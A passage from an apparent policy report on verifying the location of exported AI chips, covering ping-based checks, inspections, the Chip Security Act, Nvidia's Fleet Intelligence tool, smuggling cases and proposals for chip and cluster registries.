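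### A late reply, or none

A late reply shows only that the landmark could not confirm the chip's location. The owner may have moved the chip or deliberately slowed its reply, but a congested network or a badly routed connection could cause the same delay. A missing reply has a larger number of innocent explanations, including a power cut, a broken chip, a changed firewall setting and a machine in storage.

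*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried the method in a few exercises and identified frequent false positives as a potential problem. If 1% of 100,000 properly located chips gave a slow reading on one day, investigators would have 1,000 cases to look at. The implementation plan would therefore compare readings over hours or days and flag only a consistent pattern. Repetition removes most random errors, but a data centre with a poor connection would look suspicious every day, and someone would have to check its network route or visit it.

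Failed location checks are more useful when considered together. A chip that answered in 5 ms for a year and then began to take 40 ms has probably moved or changed networks. If a whole shipment stops responding in the same week, a regulator has good reason to ask the buyer why. AI Frontiers argues that deliberately delaying responses could also attract attention, because it could make the range of possible locations unusually wide. None of these signs would prove smuggling, but they could help BIS decide where to send its inspectors, who are few for the number of chips abroad.

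### Audits and certification

A July 2025 U.S. House draft of the Chip Security Act lists four acceptable kinds of verification. One is the delay method, which the draft calls ping-based checks. Another is a periodic on-site audit or inventory at the approved destination. The third is certification by a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips. The Commerce Department would have to determine that the company kept continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips and operated them itself. The fourth is any other method that the department finds can establish location with "significant confidence".

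An inspector can find a chip that is switched off and see whether a building is large enough to hold the chips its owner claims to have. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there, but existing record-keeping rules do not generally require owners to keep inventory logs.

Inspections can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they filled a site with non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works, and suggest confirming it with cryptographic attestation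 from a powered-on chip. This check uses the same key as the delay method but doesn't require timing the reply.

Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, particularly now that software can generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald also consider random return requests, which give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver particular chips to a place such as a US embassy. The deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, a random request for twenty would have about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres might tolerate the disruption because they already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors.

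Certification is the easiest option for a US cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. It also suits sites with no outside network connection, where a ping cannot work, and CAIS Action Fund proposes audits and certification for them. But companies that keep control of their chips are not the usual source of smuggled ones. Checks are most needed when an exporter sells to an unfamiliar foreign reseller, and certification does not help there.

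Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay checks continuously, video inspections from time to time, and site visits for risky exports or unexplained readings. This seems sensible, since a visit can settle questions that a late reply leaves open. But visits require inspectors, and the scheme Avellar and Grunewald favour for accrediting private auditors did not exist when they wrote in September 2026.

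### From network research to a working product

Network researchers had been estimating the location of internet-connected computers from delays since the early 2000s, but in 2023 the application to chips was still immature. Most security work on the subject concerned cloud companies that might secretly move customers' data to a cheaper country, and such companies are much less determined opponents than a smuggling ring. *BFT-PoLoc* describes traditional methods as very vulnerable to deliberate cheating. The report IAPS published in 2024 still left open who would run the checks, how the cryptography would work in detail and where the landmarks would go. A willing chip maker could have started work but could not have complied with a location rule straight away.

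By 2025 researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 chips, with the main components working together. They used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks. Transformer's account doesn't include a measured accuracy, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". According to rebuilding.tech, BIS had also named delay-based checks as one way for some foreign data-centre operators to show that chips had not left the country. This condition was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

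The published accuracy figures come mainly from research on ordinary computers. The implementation plan cites a study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450 landmarks. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That is plausible in a well-connected region, but it is not a measured result for AI chips worldwide. Any of these accuracies would distinguish Malaysia from China, but the larger errors would be too big to distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

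Estimates of how long a full system would take varied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible in June 2025 but gave a timescale of two to four years, while Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. That July, industry groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. CAIS Action Fund called this a delaying tactic and pointed out that nobody could prove the technology at global scale without deploying it. The industry groups' technical concern was still reasonable, because a demonstration on a few chips gives little evidence of how often a worldwide system would flag honest owners.

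In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, which uses delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country a chip is in. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described the software's precision only as comparable to that of other internet-based services. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation functions. TRT World reported that Nvidia was looking for ways to support the two older generations, Hopper and Ampere.

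CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. By then it was hard to argue that the technology was too immature to use with cooperative owners, but it is much less certain that it would work with owners who do not cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that month that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the tool. Among chips that are where their owners say they are, neither article gives the share that the tool fails to place in the right country. BIS would need that figure before it could treat a bad reading as grounds for an investigation.

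## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking tool

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of export, so they would no longer be limited to willing owners. Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), a few days after Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version. By 4 December 2026 a House committee had approved it and senators had put it into their version of the annual defence bill, but it was not law. Meanwhile, Nvidia, which had argued against built-in controls, had decided to require some foreign customers to use its own location tool.

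### Two attempts in 2025

When the bill appeared, its sponsors and Nvidia disagreed about whether chips were being smuggled to China. According to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that month that there was "no evidence" of smuggling. Reuters and other news organisations had already documented controlled chips reaching the country.

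The White House gave the idea some support in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore, with industry, using location-verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. In November 2026 the administration was still discussing the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

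Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor, next tried the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Because Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, legislators use it to carry measures that might never get a vote of their own. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), his draft for the fiscal 2026 bill, is dated 29 August 2025 and was unfinished. It contains a bracketed question about what record the Commerce Department is supposed to keep. Another clause would have made Commerce report to Congress within one year on an assessment that it had two years to complete.

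The final fiscal 2026 NDAA did not include the Chip Security Act. President Trump signed the NDAA on 18 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), and three months later the bill was still in a House committee. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reported that negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chip makers to sell to US companies before selling abroad.

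### How the requirement changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, in which individual votes are not counted, but legislative trackers record 42–0, a count that can only come from a roll call. The committee most likely agreed to the text by voice and then recorded a vote on sending the bill to the full House. Foster, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, later called the vote unanimous, and neither account reports any votes against it.

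The main requirement changed between the first bill and the committee's text:

| Version | Deadline for Commerce | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | Technology that verifies the chip's location |
| Defence-bill amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification"; audits and company certifications count |
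| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable"; audits count |

The longer deadline, the most noticeable change, may not matter much. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

The acceptance of audits probably matters more, because a chip maker could satisfy the law without adding any software if Commerce agreed that inspections were enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's text asks for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. This is a practical concern, given the allegation that smugglers linked to Super Micro filled a site with dummy servers before an inspection.

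Cost does not seem to explain the choice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that pings were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review reported this and judged pings the hardest option to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Alternatives may still be justified at sites a ping cannot reach.

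The committee's text lets Commerce choose among the mechanisms, so the law could turn out strict or lenient. One Commerce secretary could require continuous pings, and another could accept a yearly certificate from a US cloud company. Commerce is part of an administration that has not endorsed the bill.

The change from finding a chip to detecting diversion sounds like a weaker requirement, but it matches what a timed reply can show, so it is harder to classify. The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" is a concession, because a company could use it to argue that a check was impractical for a particular customer.

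The August 2025 draft already contained the clauses on kill switches, geofencing and location hardware before the June 2026 amendment. It also excluded chips not marketed for AI data centres. It did not require Commerce to regulate companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs, so the duty would fall mainly on designers such as Nvidia and AMD, not on TSMC.

Parts of the August draft were demanding, however. Export licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also have kept a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It would have had two years to assess stronger protections against tampering, and two more to require any that it identified as improvements. Chips with these improvements could have received faster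 licensing, a smaller version of the bargain CNAS had proposed in 2024.

The draft also addressed the fear that customers would switch to foreign chips without tracking. Commerce would have assessed foreign competitors every year and could have extended US export rules to their products. If that failed, it could have waived the requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver would have been a useful safeguard for American companies, and perhaps also a way for an unwilling administration to avoid enforcing the law.

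### The opponents and their influence

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that the chip measures before Congress could weaken US competitiveness and complicate export policy, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* reported. Industry executives also warned that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* noted that the measures could also hurt AMD and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that want to build data centres abroad.

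The feasibility argument is difficult to reconcile with what Nvidia has said. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course comply, but never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor answered requests for comment. Foster co-sponsors the bill and was describing private conversations, so his word alone would not be enough to establish what Nvidia said, but his account is more believable because Nvidia had a working product by then.

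The competition argument is stronger, and it does not depend on whether the technology works. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta who dislikes being tracked may prefer a Chinese chip if one is good enough. But any export control could push buyers toward Chinese chips, and a location check burdens an honest buyer much less than a refused licence does.

Direct evidence of lobbying on this bill is thinner than its supporters tend to suggest. In a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, an anonymous former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months said the company was considered the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act. Nvidia declined to comment. The trade associations opposed the bill openly in their letters, and Nvidia's 2025 blog post urged policymakers to drop built-in controls. None of this proves that companies obtained the one-year deadline. Rehman assumes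 that they did, and the timing fits, since industry groups asked Congress for a technical review in July 2025 and the longer deadline was in the draft by the end of August. But legislators could also have decided on their own that six months was too short for Commerce to write such a rule.

The best record of Nvidia's access to policymakers comes from a different decision, on selling H200 chips to China. Four members of Congress questioned Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, on 2 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales early that year. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and Teter passed these on in a call with US agencies. Whether Commerce changed the conditions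 as a result is unclear. Nvidia could nonetheless comment on export policy before it was final, and similar access would make it easier to influence a rule under the Chip Security Act.

The relationship between Nvidia and the White House may have mattered more than any letter. Hindustan Times reported that the administration's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies had helped stall earlier bills. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that the GAIN AI Act disappeared from the 2025 defence bill after Huang met Trump. The timing suggests that Huang may have had some influence, but that was a different bill from the Chip Security Act, and the timing does not show what the two men discussed.

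China also objected. After reports in July 2026 that senators would add three chip bills to the NDAA, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of arbitrary damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The warning is unlikely to have lost the bill votes in Congress.

### The smuggling cases

The committee vote came a week after US prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, whose defendants include a co-founder of the company. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that, according to the charges, an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that equipment left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and continued to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million of this equipment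 allegedly went in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when sponsors were introducing the bill and Huang was denying that there was any evidence of smuggling. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the prosecutors are right, the case only partly supports the bill. A ping might have revealed servers switched on in China, but not those still in transit. The duty to report suspicions could have helped sooner, if someone in the supply chain had suspicions and was honest about them.

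Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, attracted far more attention. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether it had diverted chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads the inquiry. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China rejects the claim and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied it directly. This mattered for chip policy because it cast doubt on both Nvidia's judgement about its customers and the administration's independence from Nvidia.

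Location checks are supposed to reveal the kind of diversion that Bloomberg reported in Shanghai, where it found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). The original sale might have looked legal, but a failed or missing location check would have given BIS a reason to question the Malaysian buyer.

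Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling changed in about two months. In early October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant. On 1 December Huang conceded to House members in closed questioning that some chips had reached China, according to The Business Times. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* described this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

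Huang did not admit that Nvidia had broken the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that the company had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". At the hearing he said that Nvidia had learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to.

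That detail may be the best argument for a statutory requirement. A supplier that cannot track its chips can stop selling new ones, but that does not bring back the chips already delivered. A law would require the exporter to arrange a way of checking before the sale, when the buyer still has a reason to agree. Huang's admission also removed the argument that there was no smuggling to detect, though it did not establish how many chips smugglers have moved. It did not affect the argument about foreign competition, which he repeated in the closed session.

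The bill would not restrict the chips that China obtains legally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, The Straits Times reported. A location check would confirm that such chips were where their licences allowed.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers

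Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence "for non-US Neocloud providers". Neocloud companies specialise in renting out AI computing power, unlike general cloud companies such as Amazon. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to apply the Commerce Department's new rule on renting chips remotely worldwide.

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company revealed it in December 2025 and became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. Exame, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early November Nvidia had made it a condition for new Southeast Asian companies that wanted the Nvidia Cloud Partner label. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to a whole class of foreign companies.

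Customers install an open-source program on their servers. It reads data such as temperature, power use and faults and sends the data to an Nvidia service. The program works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer two generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 is a Hopper chip, so there is no signed proof that its readings come from a particular chip, and an owner could probably deceive the tool more easily with H100s than with newer chips.

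Nvidia left most of the practical terms open. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that the requirement had no known start date, no list of covered chip generations and no stated consequence for companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The scope is also somewhat unclear, because Nvidia's wording covers foreign neoclouds in general, while CBS News said the requirement applies to some of them.

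Whether this counts as adopting location verification depends partly on whose position one considers. For a neocloud in Malaysia, the requirement could be compulsory in practice, because the company needs Nvidia's next generation of chips and Nvidia, which has most of the market, can refuse to sell to it without going to court. The company might worry less about a legal penalty than about losing its place in the queue for chips.

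Customers may also comply in the hope of getting help with the US government. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also called the new requirements "another hurdle" for honest buyers who had already passed screening (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The licensing system gives Nvidia part of its leverage, because Southeast Asian buyers now need a licence that an exporter might otherwise fail to obtain.

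For Nvidia itself, however, the measure is voluntary. No law prevents the company from delaying it, making exceptions for a large customer or dropping it if Congress loses interest. The announcement gives BIS no right to receive location data directly. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, so the customer under audit would hold much of the evidence. The requirement does not apply to AMD or any other chip maker.

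The requirement also leaves out many possible smugglers. A trading company that buys servers to resell them does not rent out computing power, so it is not a neocloud. The intermediary in the Super Micro case might have been outside the requirement for that reason. Megaspeed, which operated data centres, looks much more like the kind of company Nvidia had in mind. In November the tool covered roughly 100,000 processors, about a ninth of the number of chips that the administration approved for Chinese companies in half a year.

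Nvidia has voluntarily carried out part of the proposal and used commercial pressure to impose it on some customers. Location verification would become binding if Commerce wrote Fleet Intelligence into export licences, or if Congress passed the Chip Security Act and Commerce accepted the tool as a qualifying mechanism. Neither would require much new technology. The announcement could be an important step towards adoption, but the requirement has no start date or stated consequence and has not yet been shown to change what anyone does.

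Nvidia's tool could help the bill, because it makes the claim that tracking is unworkable much harder to defend. But it could also persuade some legislators that a law is unnecessary. A Reuters report carried by The Standard suggested that the tool could address some of their concerns. In the announcement, Nvidia supported legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, but on smuggling it offered only to work with Congress and the administration.

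### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Chip Security Act gained a second route into the NDAA before the Megaspeed scandal. On 15 July 2026, *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill would include the act. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for the floor. This one would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The scandal therefore cannot explain how the Chip Security Act got into the package, though it may have made the act harder to remove.

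Senate Democrats had voted the day before against starting debate on the defence bill, because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. By 6 October the two chambers were working to reconcile their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), published on 15 October, compares the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. The Chip Security Act was thus in the text that senators were negotiating from, a weaker position than having passed the Senate.

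The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. Republican leaders also became more open to the idea. The Business Times reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, and argued that Republicans had a reason to settle the terms before losing control. The election and the scandal came within days of each other, so it is hard to tell which influenced the leaders more.

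Senator Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, the day of Huang's public testimony, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, so his opposition could have given negotiators a reason to drop the measures. Members of his committee were still asking for them to go into the year-end package, so the matter was not settled.

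Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the bills would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His organisation is an advocacy group and his figure covers all the bills, so the chance for the Chip Security Act alone could be lower. The White House might object, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wants the military spending.

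If Trump signed the measure in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the checks. If negotiators leave it out and Congress does not pass it separately before the new Congress begins on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Infobae reported that Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This is close to the proposal he dropped from the first bill in 2025.

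## Registries of chips and computing clusters

A chip registry would keep a current record of where each chip should be and who should have it. A regulator needs this information as well as location checks, which can show only where a chip is. No government is known to have had a full registry by early December 2026, although the United States had begun to collect some of the information and Malaysia planned to.

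Other records and checks provide only part of the information that a chip registry would. A manufacturer's sales records usually show only the first buyer. Gigabyte confirmed that the servers found in Shanghai had first gone to Malaysia, but this did not explain how they left. A location check shows where a chip is but not who owns it. A register of large clusters leaves out chips in warehouses and small groups, and it need not identify individual chips.

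### What an entry would contain

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald set out the best-known design in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They thought a primary problem in enforcing the chip controls was that BIS could not reliably know where exported chips were supposed to be. They proposed a licence that BIS would normally approve, on condition that the exporter reported what it had shipped and to whom. BIS already required similar reports after shipments of certain high-performance computers.

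A registry entry would need at least the chip's identification number, its owner and its location. CNAS also wanted a report whenever an owner resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Many owners keep their chips in someone else's data centre, so they would have to arrange any inspection with the company that runs it.

Resale is probably the hardest part. Suppose a company in Singapore buys 2,000 chips and sells 500 to a company in Jakarta. If only the seller reports the sale, the registry may list a buyer that does not exist. If both companies must report it, a sale that the buyer never confirms will stand out. The 2023 outline does not settle who would report. It suggests that exporters use contracts to require their customers to get the appropriate BIS licence before reselling. But later owners have no contract with the exporter, so the duty could weaken with each resale.

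### Random inspection

A registry consists of what owners have claimed, and an owner who has smuggled chips can report them as destroyed. CNAS therefore paired the registry with random inspections:

1. Every two weeks, BIS draws chip identification numbers at random from the registry.
2. The owners have a short time to post those chips to a US Commercial Service office, of which there were 30 worldwide.
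3. Staff check the identification number, look for tampering and read the package receipt to see where the parcel came from.
4. BIS returns the chip within a day or two.

If a chip does not arrive, BIS can investigate its owner, visit the owner's premises or issue a temporary order that stops the owner from buying more. It can also investigate previous owners. That gives sellers a reason to care who their customers are, even after the sale.

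If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, each random check has a 1 − *f* chance of picking a chip that is still in place. The chance that *n* checks find at least one missing chip is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time.

| Share of registered chips missing | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
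| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the size of the registry, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million chips as on 100,000 if the same share is missing. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, which is far too many to leave undetected. CNAS started from 10,000 missing chips, roughly enough for a large training cluster. It estimated in 2023 that about a million controlled chips had been exported, so 10,000 was 1% of the total, and BIS would need 229 checks to be 90% confident of finding at least one missing chip. Doing this every six months would take about 460 checks a year.

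If the number of exported chips grew to ten million, the same 10,000 would be only 0.1% of them, and BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year. An estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk gave the same number of checks.

Targeting would reduce the number of checks needed. If all 10,000 missing chips belonged to a group of risky resellers that owned 100,000 chips, BIS could reach 90% confidence with 22 checks of that group. CNAS suggested inspecting trusted companies less often for this reason. BIS might misjudge who is risky, so it would still need to check some of the others.

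The disruption to honest owners looks small. CNAS's rate comes to one chip in 2,000 each year, while it expected about 100 in 2,000 to fail and need replacing anyway. Even at the much lower failure rate of 0.45%, nine in 2,000 would fail.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a series of passed checks, since parcels get lost and owners miss deadlines. Even if every failure reflects a missing chip, one failure in 300 checks does not establish large-scale smuggling, because there is a 26% chance of at least one failure when only 0.1% of chips are missing. BIS would need to investigate individual failures or draw a larger sample.

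The formula also assumes that a missing chip always fails the check. If owners could fool inspectors half the time, such as by bringing chips back from China before the deadline, the 95% chance in the example would fall to about 78%. BIS could make up for this by roughly doubling the number of checks.

### Chips that nobody registered

Checking more registered chips would not detect chips that were never registered, so the 95% figure applies only to chips in the registry. If a million registered chips were all in place and smugglers had moved another 50,000 unregistered ones, inspectors could check every chip in the registry and find nothing wrong.

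Chips that left the United States before the registry began could stay off the list. So could chips that an American customer bought and later smuggled out, since CNAS's registry would cover exports. CNAS also considered exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while that part of the market stayed small. A network of buyers would need at least 1,250 such purchases to collect 10,000 chips, which would be laborious but possible.

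The best remedy is probably to register chips before they are shipped, so that the seller rather than the buyer makes the first entry. Few companies design these chips, and BIS could compare the number each company made with the number it had registered or sold domestically. A large gap would show that chips were missing from the records, but not where they were. For older chips, BIS could start from sales records and ask the first buyers to account for them, but some of those buyers may no longer exist.

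Better records would have been useful because estimates of smuggling have been very uncertain. In 2023 Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their estimate for 2024 as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Even the low end of that range matches the amount of smuggling the inspections were meant to detect. A programme that covered those chips would probably have found some missing.

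### The duty to report large clusters

The US government came closer to a register of clusters than to a register of chips. Executive Order 14110, which required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, also told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

On 26 January 2024, BIS began a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models. A company that owned a large cluster but only rented it out might not have received the survey. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system that would have covered cluster owners directly (Federal Register, 2024).

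The proposed threshold was a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second, in machines connected by a data-centre network faster than 300 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach it. At peak speed, a cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Companies above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have notified BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would be covered and that they would spend 5,000 hours a year in total on reporting.

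The rule would have imposed a modest burden and given BIS little information about smuggling. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the size CNAS worried about, would have been a tenth of the threshold. The duty would have applied to US citizens and residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, so a Singapore company with a data centre in Malaysia would normally have been exempt. Companies also would not have had to list individual chips or report resales.

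The proposal was mainly about AI developers. BIS's questions had to cover four topics, all about models, including their security and the results of safety tests. BIS could also have asked about other things, such as a cluster's location, but the proposed text did not require it to.

BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. It argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models, so the government had to know who could build them. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, three months before President Trump revoked the order, and there is no sign that BIS ever issued a final version. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the survey power in the 1950 law intact, so it seems more likely that the new administration did not want the reports than that it lacked a way to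 require them.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have gathered information about some foreign data centres through its Data Center Validated End-User programme. BIS would have approved operators in advance, instead of licensing each shipment, if they accepted security and reporting conditions. This could have produced good inventories of the chips held by large, established companies, but smugglers would have been unlikely to apply. The programme ended with the rest of the tier system in November 2026 (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

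### Why BIS did not build a chip registry

The number of chips does little to explain why registries were not adopted. A database can easily hold ten million entries, and with random sampling, inspectors would need to check only a few thousand chips a year.

Money is a better explanation, although the sums were small. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million, because BIS could use some of its existing inspections. A full programme would cost $10–12 million a year, or about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget. Almost all of that would be fixed costs, including about $9.9 million for 33 staff, as well as scanners and a stock of spare chips to lend to owners. At $200 each, 5,000 inspections would add $1 million.

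BIS had limited resources, however. In 2021 it carried out about 1,000 checks on the users of all the goods it controlled, about 90% of them after shipment. Its core budget had grown by only about 2.5% since 2020 after inflation, despite a large increase in its duties. CNAS asked Congress to give BIS about $57 million more a year, most of it to modernise enforcement in general. A shortage of money could explain why BIS had no worldwide programme, but it is a less convincing reason for not running a pilot.

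BIS probably had enough legal authority over the first sale, since it can attach reporting conditions to an export licence and had done so for high-performance computers. Its authority is less certain after several resales, when the owner may be a foreign company with no licence and no American assets. BIS could refuse that company more chips, but the threat is weak if the company does not plan to buy any.

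Commercial secrecy is a serious objection, because a complete registry would show how many chips each AI company had and where, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to know. BIS called the information companies would report under its 2024 proposal "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. It promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. Similar protection could cover a chip registry, but a leak would do much more harm if all the records were in one place.

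The lack of a sponsor seems to be the most important reason chip registries were not adopted. No bill requiring a full registry appears to have reached Congress by December 2026. The closest was the Chip Security Act, whose August 2025 draft made Commerce's record of exported chips optional. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the think tank BISI, describes the version approved in March 2026 as giving Commerce authority to verify the ownership and location of exported chips. Authority to verify ownership would be useful, but it would not require every owner to report a resale.

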